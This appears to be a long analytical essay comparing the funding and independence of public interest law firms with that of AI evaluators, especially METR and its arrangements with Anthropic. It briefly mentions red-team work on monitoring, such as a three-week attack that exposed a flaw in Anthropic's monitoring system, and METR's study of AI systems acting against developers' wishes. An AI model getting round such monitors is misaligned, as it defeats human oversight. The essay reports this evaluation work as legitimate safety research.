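The groups also changed what they worked on. Housing rose from 5% to 12% of their effort, while environmental protection fell from 14% to 5% and consumer protection from 12% to 8%.

Part of the apparent sharp shift from foundation to government funding comes from whom the researchers surveyed. As Cummings points out, the 2004 survey included legal aid organisations and the 1975 survey did not. The federal programme had more than four times as many lawyers in 1972 as the public interest firms had in 1975. If the 1975 researchers had counted the programme's lawyers, they would probably have found that government was already paying most lawyers in the field.

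The same caution applies to the growth in the average number of lawyers. In 2004, the 54 organisations with LSC money averaged almost 32 lawyers each. The others averaged fewer than eight, hardly more than the typical firm in 1975.

The LSC-funded groups had four times as many lawyers as the others, but their average budget was only about a quarter larger ($3.7 million against $2.9 million). They spent 83% of their effort on direct legal services, compared with 55% for groups without LSC money. Nielsen and Albiston conclude that public interest law had split into a large, publicly funded part that mostly helps individual poor people and a privately funded part free to pursue wider reforms. They suggest that the private groups may do more to change the system despite having less money.

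That is plausible, but the survey measured how groups spent their time, not what they achieved. It also can't show how much of the difference Congress caused. Legal aid offices had concentrated on everyday cases long before 1996, and groups that wanted to bring class actions had reason to avoid LSC's money. A survey of the same offices before and after the conditions took effect would have been more informative.

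*Funding the Cause* (Albiston and Nielsen, 2014) asked more directly about the conditions. Respondents reported that restrictions on their funding made it harder to negotiate good settlements, achieve wider reforms and represent vulnerable communities. The landlord with 300 tenants would have had little reason to offer generous terms to a lawyer who could neither sue on behalf of all his tenants nor claim her fees from him, which helps to explain the first complaint. But the respondents were describing 2004, and LSC-funded lawyers have since regained the right to claim fees.

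Although the restrictions applied to every recipient, they hampered liberal groups more than conservative ones. Conservative groups received a much smaller share of their budgets from federal and state grants and more from private contributions, so they were less likely to be subject to bans on class actions, fees or lobbying.

### Attempts to close the corporation

President Donald Trump proposed closing LSC in all four budgets of his first term, and Congress increased its funding each time. In 2025 he proposed closing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Services Corporation Funding Would Be Halved by House GOP* (2025) reports that he requested $21 million for an "orderly closeout", while House Republicans proposed $300 million. A Senate committee voted for $566 million. Congress agreed on $540 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a cut of 3.6% according to LSC's *In bipartisan show of support,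 House passes $540M for legal services*. Trump signed the funding into law in January 2026.

Less than three months later, the White House again asked for $21 million to close LSC, this time as part of an effort "to redefine the proper role of the federal government", Law360 reported. LSC asked for $2.14 billion. In May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 along party lines to approve $268 million for LSC, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee released the text of their own bill for that year, which would keep LSC open (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

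Inflation has done more lasting damage to the Legal Services Corporation than the attempts to close it. The corporation's *House advances funding bill* notes that $268 million would be its smallest budget since 1983, when it received $241 million. The 1983 budget, set after Reagan's cuts, would be worth $760 million today, so even the current budget buys almost 30% less. The current budget comes to about $10 for each of the more than 52 million people who now qualify for help.

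Other funders have not filled the gap. LSC's grantees reported losing more than $112 million of their other funding since 2023, over 30% of the total, as money from other federal programmes fell sharply. A single change of government can threaten all of an office's federal grants, even if they come from several agencies.

### Pressure on law firms' free work

Large law firms also do pro bono work, representing poor people and charities for free. By 2005, 138 firms had accepted a challenge from the American Bar Association to spend 3% to 5% of their billable hours on it. These firms' income comes from paying clients, so their pro bono work might seem safe from political pressure.

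In March 2025 Trump began issuing executive orders against law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders typically suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their entry to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Paul Weiss, one of the firms, promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the White House both supported, such as helping veterans, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight firms that had not received orders made similar agreements, bringing the total pledged to about $940 million.

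Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. Federal judges ruled for all four in 2025, finding the orders unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

The $940 million is more than LSC's annual budget, but it amounts to much less legal help. If the firms value their time at $1,000 an hour, they promised 940,000 hours over several years. LSC's grantees had 3,845 lawyers in 2002, according to figures Cummings cites. At 2,000 hours a year each, those lawyers would work 940,000 hours in six or seven weeks. The firms may also have counted work they would have done anyway.

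Firms had favoured some causes over others long before 2025. Skadden, which pledged $100 million, runs a fellowship that paid the salaries of more than 500 young public interest lawyers in its first twenty years. Cummings reported in 2011 that the fellowship did not fund environmental or immigration projects. The 2025 agreements differed in giving the president a say in the causes. Paul Weiss's chairman told colleagues that the administration would not dictate which cases the firm took. But a firm that has just made a deal to end a dispute with the president has good reason to decline a case against his administration, for example on behalf of immigrants facing deportation.

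### Reach and political exposure

The best argument for federal money is the number of people it reaches. LSC funds 129 organisations, which cover every state and, according to its own figures, help more than 6 million people a year. That total includes people who received education or legal information, so many of them did not have a lawyer in court. Even so, none of the foundation-funded firms came close to this scale. A tenant with an eviction hearing this week needs somebody nearby who is available that day, and a test case in Washington will not help her in time.

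LSC's grantees still can't serve about half of the eligible people who ask for help. Most of the people they do serve would probably have no lawyer otherwise, so the conditions are worth accepting for everyday cases. But the conditions still do harm, because poor people often have the same problem as their neighbours, and the lawyers who see the pattern first can't bring a class action to fix it. Privately funded groups have to bring those cases, and they need the offices that see the clients to tell them about the pattern.

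LSC has survived partly because its grantees have clients in every congressional district. When the House committee debated the 2026 cut, Representative Sanford Bishop of Georgia described them as offices his constituents turn to "when they have nowhere else to go". AI evaluators have no such clients, so a member of Congress who voted to end grants for testing AI models would be unlikely to hear from constituents who had lost a service. These grants could therefore be easier to abolish than legal aid.

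An evaluator that accepts government money would also need to check whether the conditions cover only the grant or all of its money. Suppose a grant supplied a third of the budget of Larch, the hypothetical evaluator with eight staff, on condition that Larch did not test AI systems used by the government itself. If the condition covered only the grant, Larch's foundation could still pay for those tests. Under a rule like the one from 1996, Larch could not run them with anyone's money, and it would be too small to split into two organizations.

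## Public interest law firms funded by business

Politicians who lost cases to legal aid lawyers tried to restrict those lawyers, but companies that lost to environmental and consumer groups could also set up nonprofit law firms of their own. From 1973, business leaders and conservative donors founded firms that had the same legal form and tax exemption as the ones Ford had funded, and that were also called public interest law firms. Many of these donors had money at stake in the firms' cases, so the firms are a useful test of how much donors influence the work they pay for.

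### Copying the model

In August 1971 Lewis Powell, the lawyer who had advised Ford that its new firms would not qualify for tax exemption, wrote a memo to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association. He complained that liberal groups were exploiting the courts and urged business to do the same, because the judiciary "may be the most important instrument for social, economic and political change". Nixon appointed him to the Supreme Court soon afterwards. The law professor Ann Southworth, who interviewed 72 prominent lawyers for conservative and libertarian groups in 2001 and 2002, considers the memo important in persuading business to pay for lawsuits (*Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*, 2005).

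Jefferson Decker's history *The Other Rights Revolution* (2008) traces the first of the new firms to two men, Ronald Zumbrun and J. Simon Fluor. Zumbrun had helped Governor Reagan plan a cut in California's welfare spending and then defend it against more than a dozen lawsuits. Fluor ran a construction company and resented the environmental lawsuits delaying projects such as the Alaska pipeline. In March 1973 they and a few other businessmen and lawyers founded the Pacific Legal Foundation in Sacramento, with a first budget of less than $200,000. Fluor chaired the board and Zumbrun ran the legal work.

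Zumbrun originally wanted to help government lawyers defend laws like Reagan's, perhaps under paid contracts. But the state's lawyers were already defending them, and the Democrat who succeeded Reagan was not going to hire Pacific. The firm began suing government agencies instead, often using its opponents' methods. In 1979 it fought a $350 million sewage plant in Los Angeles partly by arguing that the plant would endanger a rare butterfly and that whales and pelicans fed on marine life that the sewage helped sustain.

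By 1978 an umbrella group called the National Legal Center for the Public Interest had helped create six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Denver, Kansas City, Philadelphia and Washington.

### What the tax rules allowed

After the 1970 dispute over the environmental firms, the IRS required tax-exempt law firms to represent a broad public interest rather than a private one. It explained in a 1975 ruling that the people a firm represented must lack "a sufficient economic interest to warrant the utilization of private counsel", but it set no political criteria.

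Firms funded by the Ford Foundation had argued that no single consumer had enough at stake to hire a lawyer, and conservatives could make the same argument about taxpayers. One founder told Southworth that other groups had already chosen fields such as the environment and welfare, so his group "staked out a claim" to taxpayers and small businesses. The Pacific Legal Foundation received its tax exemption about three months after it was founded.

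Corporate donors probably gained more from a charity's respectability than from the tax deduction for their gifts, since a company could usually deduct its own lawyers' fees as a business expense. An argument against pollution rules, for example, sounds more respectable coming from a charity than from an oil company.

### Whose interests the firms served

In a 1984 *Yale Law Journal* article that Southworth quotes, Tulane law professor Oliver Houck wrote that business leaders had created and funded the new firms and still largely directed them. He questioned whether such firms deserved charitable status. Other critics called them a tax dodge, because companies could use charitable donations to pay for lawsuits they would otherwise have had to bring themselves.

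The Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver fits Houck's description closely. Joseph Coors, who ran his family's brewing company, organised it in the mid-1970s. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, he gave $25,000 towards its launch and the National Legal Center gave $50,000. Decker found the minutes of a 1978 meeting at which Coors asked the firm's directors for donations and told them the money was "in effect, an investment" in their personal and business futures. The firm also told its fundraisers to approach executives in particular industries and explain how its lawsuits would "directly affect" them.

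Most of the firm's directors came from mining, timber, agriculture and oil. A separate litigation board recommended cases and could veto new ones. Its members included a lawyer who already represented business owners against the federal workplace safety agency. Some donors were running the firm, so they did not need to threaten to withdraw their money to influence it.

Decker's account of the two firms' cases shows a wider range of beneficiaries:

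| Firm | What it argued | Who stood to gain directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific | The government should allow DDT, by then a banned pesticide, against a moth that was killing trees | Timber companies |
| Pacific | A zoning change that leaves land without any practical use requires compensation | San Diego Gas and Electric, which owned the land |
| Pacific | California's coastal agency should let a bookkeeper build a one-bedroom house by the sea | The bookkeeper |
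| Mountain States | A mining company should be able to cross a possible wilderness area to reach its site | The mining company |
| Mountain States | The government had used poor science to reduce grazing on eroded federal land | 33 small ranchers |

The electricity company did not need a charity's help, because it could usually pass its legal costs on to its customers. But the bookkeeper, Viktoria Consiglio, was the sort of client the tax rule described. She had bought her plot with an inheritance, and by the time Pacific took her case, legal bills were taking much of her income.

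Pacific generally answered its critics by arguing that there is no single public interest, only many groups with conflicting interests. It thought that environmentalists represented a small minority with strong views, whereas most people wanted low taxes, cheap goods and economic growth. Another founder saw the need to raise money as a kind of democratic test. He told Southworth that if a firm couldn't sell its programme to the public, it probably wasn't a public interest firm. By 1981 Pacific was reporting 12,000 contributions, with some from every state.

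That is a reasonable answer to people who thought only liberals could serve the public. It doesn't answer Houck's complaint about donors, since a company can give far more than thousands of small supporters. Having a sympathetic client doesn't answer it either, because Pacific could sincerely defend Consiglio and serve its corporate donors in the same case. Decker points out that large developers would also benefit from rulings that limited the coastal agency's power.

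The dispute over the name continued for decades. A lawyer for the liberal firm Public Advocates joked that Pacific was a public interest firm in the way that ketchup was a vegetable under Reagan's school lunch rules. In *The public interest*, an article for Pacific's website, Radford (2010) argued that the term had always been a cover for left-wing foundations that wanted to fund activists with tax-free money. Dozens of conservative groups now use the term. The IRS test is fairer than either side's definition because it depends on who could have afforded a lawyer. But it works best on individual cases, and a firm's tax exemption covers all of its work.

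### A conservative critique

Michael Horowitz, who later became the chief lawyer at Reagan's budget office, agreed with much of the liberal criticism. The Sarah Scaife Foundation, one of the firms' main funders, had paid him to study the firms. In his report of about 1980, he wrote that people saw them as dominated by business, and that this was "unhappily not wide of the mark" for many of them.

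Horowitz worried more about the firms' lack of influence than about fairness to taxpayers. He predicted they would achieve little while they remained an arm of businesses that could afford their own lawyers. Law students believed they could either serve the public interest or sell out to a company, and a firm that seemed to speak for companies gave them no reason to think otherwise. Without good recruits, the firms had hired what he called "appallingly mediocre" lawyers.

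He also thought they had copied the form of liberal firms without understanding their methods. Liberal firms specialised, worked closely with federal agencies and chose clients whose cases might change the law. Most of the conservative firms were far from Washington and spent much of their time on amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted by someone outside the case. These briefs are cheap and can impress donors. When an Idaho businessman won the right to refuse safety inspectors who had no warrant, Mountain States claimed the ruling as a victory when raising funds, although Decker concludes that its brief had little effect.

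Horowitz may have underrated such briefs. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted what companies could spend on ballot measures. Pacific, two other new firms and the Chamber of Commerce had filed briefs against the law. Southworth reports in *Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court* (2025) that the five-to-four decision relied on a theory from the briefs against the law about the public's interest in hearing from companies. Powell, who had written the memo to the Chamber seven years earlier, assembled the majority.

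The report's recommendations were unusually blunt for a funder-commissioned study. Unlike Ford's researchers, Horowitz judged the firms themselves. He told conservative foundations to stop funding most of the existing firms, find clients other than large corporations, recruit from the best law schools and give up control over the firms' agendas.

### The second generation

Conservative foundations followed much of this advice. In the 1980s they stopped funding many of the early firms, several of which ran into financial trouble, and began to coordinate their grants. Officials at the Olin, Scaife and Smith Richardson foundations discussed with each other which groups to support. The foundations also helped fund the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers that started at two law schools and gave the newer firms a source of recruits.

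Foundation officials sometimes approached lawyers with ideas rather than waiting for proposals. One lawyer told Southworth that after he wrote a book about how he wanted to change the law, a foundation director asked whether he would like to put it into practice. The newer firms more often represented clients directly rather than filing briefs in other people's cases, which let them choose the facts a court would rule on.

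The Institute for Justice, a libertarian firm founded in 1991, is among the best known. Its founders, Chip Mellor and Clint Bolick, had both worked at Mountain States. The Institute described its purpose as preserving "freedom of opportunity" and challenging government control over people's lives. This goal can put a firm at odds with other conservatives and with businesses that benefit from regulation. When gay men challenged a Texas law against sodomy in the Supreme Court, the Institute supported them, while more than a dozen conservative groups took the other side. Southworth found that some libertarian firms also tried to distance themselves from large companies.

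These firms still depended on private donors, who could influence the work without choosing cases. *Funding the Cause* found that conservative groups in general depended on private donors too. One lawyer told Southworth that foundations had once given money for a broad programme but now expected "a pretty well-defined product". Groups working on similar issues, which a lawyer at a religious liberty group compared to people fishing in a small pond, competed for the same grants and for credit when they won.

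Pacific survived the change and grew. ProPublica's *Pacific Legal Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists revenue of $47.9 million in 2024 and assets of $114 million. Consumer Watchdog, the group that challenges insurance prices in California, added up gifts to Pacific from conservative foundations between 2015 and 2022. Its figures for five sources come to just over $8 million, or about $1 million a year. The total excludes money from two funds that can conceal the original donor, and Pacific's revenue may have been lower in those years. Even so, Pacific now seems too large for any one of the five to control by threatening to stop giving.

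### Money, beliefs or clients

The source of the money explains part of the difference between the two generations. According to Southworth, the early firms took money directly from companies, and donors' interests often determined their projects. But foundations supported the early firms too. Three business donors together gave Mountain States $17,000 in 1978, while the Scaife Foundation gave it $55,000 in May of that year alone. Mountain States was still attentive to the oil and mining industries, which suggests that foundation money is not enough to make a firm independent.

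The lawyers' beliefs don't clearly distinguish the generations either. James Watt, the first head of Mountain States, was a committed conservative who found amicus briefs too passive and wanted to threaten officials with lawsuits in front of television cameras. Horowitz exempted both Mountain States and Pacific from many of his criticisms. The Institute for Justice's founders presumably held libertarian views before they left.

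The choice of clients matters more, and it was the change outsiders could see most easily. But Pacific was already representing small landowners in the 1970s, when companies were still among its major donors. Clients like Consiglio made its claim to be a public interest law firm more convincing, but their cases didn't show who had decided that coastal property was worth litigating over.

Control over the choice of clients probably best explains how the same foundation could support a weak firm in 1978 and a much better one in 1991. Southworth reports that after Horowitz's study, funders gave the groups' leaders more freedom to plan their own strategy. Lawyers who already had strong views could then choose clients to suit a long campaign rather than a donor's current problem.

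The evidence for this comes mostly from the recollections of people who founded or led the groups. Founders of newer firms competed with the older firms for grants, which gave them a reason to describe the older firms as tools of business. Southworth did not try to establish whether any particular firm served its donors' private interests. Republican presidents had been appointing conservatives to the courts, so the newer firms argued before more sympathetic judges, and their victories don't prove that they were better run.

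Because Coors was not paying for investigations of his own brewery, the closest equivalent in AI would be a company that funds tests of a rival's models, or one that sells protection against the dangers the tests reveal. Suppose such a company gave Larch, the hypothetical evaluator with eight staff, $500,000 and took a seat on Larch's board. Larch could report every result honestly and still test only the models its donor wanted to see criticised. Other researchers could repeat its tests, but they would not know which tests it had chosen not to run. Larch would do better to take the money without the board member, and to publish its reasons for choosing each model before it began testing.

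## METR, an evaluator funded by donations

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, refuses money from the companies it assesses, unlike the business-backed law firms, which took money from people with a stake in their cases. Donors pay METR's staff, as they paid the lawyers at the first public interest law firms. But METR needs the companies' permission to do its most useful work, and some donors to AI safety own shares in those companies.

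### From pilot tests to an independent nonprofit

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its early work included testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before release. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary use does not) and never had access to the version OpenAI released. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to publish what it found.

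Some people nevertheless came to think of METR as an auditor of the industry. METR corrected them in a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which describes the tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide "meaningful oversight".

METR's website now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. Many of them could work at an AI company instead, so METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main workstreams in 2026, which cover what AI systems can do, how risky companies' use of them is, and how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. The total, roughly $15 million, is about two and a half times what TURN, the California consumer group,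 collects in a year for challenging utilities. This was a request to donors, so METR's actual spending may have been different.

### Who pays

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. About $17 million of that was for METR. RAND's *Canary* page quotes its president, Jason Matheny, on the appeal of assessing systems "while still in development". Outsiders can do this only if a developer lets them.

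The grant was large but would not last long at these salaries. If a researcher cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, $17 million would pay for 25 researchers for about 16 months. METR therefore has to keep raising money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which it sent to donors in June, attributes recent hires, including an experienced chief operating officer, to their support.

The other donors METR names include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts. Britain's AI Security Institute has also contributed. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

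This looks healthier than the public interest law firms' position in the early 1970s, when Ford supplied more than half of all donations to them. Marian Wright Edelman, who preferred small grants from many foundations, would probably have approved. But METR's list does not give amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether losing one or two donors could cripple METR, as Ford's change of priorities threatened to cripple some law firms.

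### Free tokens and employees' gifts

METR has never accepted payment from an AI company, but it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge for them by the million.

Free tokens from an AI company can be worth a lot to METR. If METR gave a model 200 difficult tasks and ten attempts at each, at $50 an attempt, the test would cost $100,000 at list prices. If the company stopped providing free tokens, METR's donors could cover that bill for a public model, but they could not buy access to an unreleased one. The company's permission is therefore worth more to METR than the discount.

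METR has become stricter about donations from AI company employees. As recently as 2025, it was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. With a budget of $15 million, METR could have raised about $7 million under that rule from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it assessed. According to its *Why donate?* page, METR now can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

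Under the new rule, METR gives up donations from AI company employees, who are among the people most worried about AI risk and, in many cases, among those most able to give. As the page words it, the rule still allows donations from investors and, apparently, from former employees who kept their shares. METR also has a longer conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove, which is probably the best it can do about the remaining cases.

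### How much of the money comes from AI

Anthropic's funding announcements show that its investors overlap with METR's donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first round in 2021. He has also been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same Anthropic round. Jane Street invested in a 2025 round.

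Other donors' fortunes are much older. The Packard Foundation's money came from Hewlett-Packard and the Pew Charitable Trusts' from oil. But almost any large endowment now owns some shares in companies such as Google and Microsoft, so METR could not realistically limit itself to donors with no financial interest in AI.

The overlap may soon grow. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If one of them had shares worth $10 billion, the pledge would come to $8 billion. Most of the money may go to other causes, but even 1% of that $8 billion would provide $80 million for AI evaluation, nearly five times METR's share of the Audacious grant.

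METR's rule would stop a founder who still worked at Anthropic from donating or directing a donation. A foundation that a founder had endowed but did not control would be a harder case. Suppose it still held $1 billion of Anthropic's shares when METR published a damaging report, and the price fell by 5%. The foundation would lose $50 million, more than three times the sum METR sought for 2026. Its staff might support METR anyway, since worry about AI could be the reason the foundation existed. But the foundation would be a more convincing independent funder if it sold the shares first.

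Donors can also influence an evaluator without wanting to protect their investments. The Garland Fund's directors had nothing to gain financially from the NAACP's lawsuits, but historians still argue about how far their money changed the NAACP's priorities. METR specialises in the danger that people might lose control of AI systems. Many of the wealthy people who take that danger seriously move in the same circles as the founders of AI companies, and they may be less interested in other problems, such as how AI affects people claiming welfare. METR's staff evidently care about loss of control too, so it would be very hard to find a project they had dropped because donors disliked it.

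### How the terms of access changed

In October 2026, a six-person METR team began receiving employee-like access to Anthropic. Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When it announced the arrangement on 15 October, Anthropic said it wants to account publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. The evaluators can read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture.

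Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. If it does, METR may tell readers so, and say whether any findings depend significantly on what was removed.

This is much better than earlier terms. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on AI systems that might act against their users' or developers' wishes. They had agreed to do it before the new arrangement. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it has allowed, and they can't know how it would have treated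 a harsher one.

| METR's work | What a company could block | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Publication of any findings | Nothing without permission |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Use of its own non-public information | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 (older terms) | The whole review or any part of it | That the company had a veto and made no redactions |
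| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Publication of its non-public information | That the company had redacted evidence, and whether findings depended on it |

### The cost of good relations

METR needed four competitors to cooperate at once for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their secrets the public report could include. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small changes in response.

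METR let companies withdraw silently, so a company that disliked its private report could leave, and the public report would cover the others without showing that it had ever joined. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but under these terms they cannot rule out that a fifth joined and left.

Because it needed good relations with the companies, METR left out some unflattering claims and rarely objected to redactions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note in the text. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, understandably, because a company that expected a bad ranking would be less likely to return for the next round. But a government or customer trying to learn which company was the most careless would have found little help in the report.

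A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right for the pilot, in which a company had little to lose by leaving quietly. It may be less true now that Anthropic has publicly promised access, since METR could publicize it if Anthropic withdrew that access.

Companies can also influence what METR works on. The three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system, which exposed a serious flaw, began with a proposal from an Anthropic employee. METR was free to decline, and the project was clearly worth doing. But METR can't count on employees of every company to suggest tests that might embarrass their employer.

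### What METR found in November

METR's assessment of research acceleration is the best test so far of how these terms work. In it, METR examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does some of the research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, outsiders may have less time to notice a danger and respond.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave them free tokens, mostly for data analysis, but no payment. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

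Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4.

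News reports left out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, introduced the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that the result was limited to well-specified tasks. It is much easier to measure whether a model can pass more tests than whether it can choose a promising research question.

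### What readers can check

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying the details might help rival developers speed up. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A reader can therefore examine the index, see how the estimate changes under different assumptions, and compare the scores of released models with results from other testers. These checks are enough to show that some acceleration is likely, but not to choose between 1.1 and 2.9. METR prefers a figure near two partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. In a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. Without it, readers can't judge for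 themselves whether the acceleration will continue.

Trusting METR's honesty does not fully solve this problem. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. Another honest evaluator might have read the same documents and settled on 1.5. If the evidence were public, other people could reanalyse it and reveal such disagreements, but because it is hidden, only METR and Anthropic can debate how to interpret it.

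Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the problem METR was investigating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. METR reported this rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But Anthropic decides what counts as dangerous to reveal. A fact can be both useful to competitors and embarrassing to the company, and readers can't tell which concern led Anthropic to remove it.

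The headline finding is only a modest test of METR's independence, because it was at most mildly unwelcome to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

METR's comments on Anthropic's own reporting are a better test. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, it was less certain in the internal version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". People who read only the public version could not have known that Anthropic thought it was so close to two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97,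 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR had criticised Anthropic before. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published this finding with an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's staff can also go further than its official reports. METR had said only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that from her own reading a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

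All this is good evidence that METR will contradict a company that gives it access. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if the company threatened to end that access, since nobody has reported such a threat.

### Credibility without power

Some campaigners for stricter AI laws think evaluators such as METR do more harm than good. They argue that a test makes people safer only if somebody has to act on a bad result. METR can't stop a company from training or releasing a model, and these critics know of no case where an outside evaluation has forced a company to stop. Meanwhile, the company can point to the evaluators in its offices as a sign that it is acting responsibly.

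The critics also want companies to have to prove that a model is safe before they continue. If a company may continue until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, the public bears the risk whenever the evidence is unclear. The critics add that evaluation attracts money and talented people that might otherwise go to campaigns for such a rule, and that evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason not to support laws those companies oppose.

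The point about power is correct, and METR conceded as much about its early work. METR's reports can also reassure people. When METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, it gave the company a more credible defence than the company could have written itself. If METR was right, people should be reassured. But the public has to take part of the reasoning on trust, and a company that benefits from that trust can still ignore METR's next warning.

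Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. In the United States, drug manufacturers had to show from 1938 that a new drug was safe, but only from 1962 that it worked, and by then the regulator had decades of experience. If working methods and trained evaluators already exist when legislators decide to act, the law mainly has to make cooperation compulsory.

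METR has some evidence for this. Many AI developers have adopted safety policies based on an approach METR prototyped, in which a company plans stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. At least one government unit uses Hawk, the software METR built to run large numbers of tests. The *Frontier Risk Report* also showed that an evaluator can assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model, which matters when a company uses its most capable models only internally. METR could hardly have shown this without the companies' help.

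One weakness of the drug comparison is that manufacturers had to obey even the early laws. The reply also doesn't show that voluntary evaluation brings compulsory rules closer. Voluntary evaluation could delay them if politicians decide that companies are already giving evaluators access. But the November assessment led Mowshowitz, who welcomed Anthropic's cooperation, to support a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would legally compel it to hand over evidence. METR had told readers that important evidence was missing and roughly what kind, so they knew what to ask for.

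A regulator would want to copy only some of METR's methods. METR let companies withdraw quietly and avoided comparing them because it needed them to come back. A regulator with legal powers could rank the companies and report any that refused to cooperate. It would still need to give companies a chance to correct factual errors and to tell readers which conclusions depend on secret evidence. METR has tried ways of doing both.

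## Evaluators paid by the companies they test

METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it can hire only as many evaluators as its donors will fund. Other evaluators charge the companies they test, much as accountants charge the companies they audit. An AI company can afford far more evaluation than most donors can, but it can also stop buying from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

The sums involved grew sharply in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models and give independent evaluators more access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026). In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day.

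### Anthropic and Accenture

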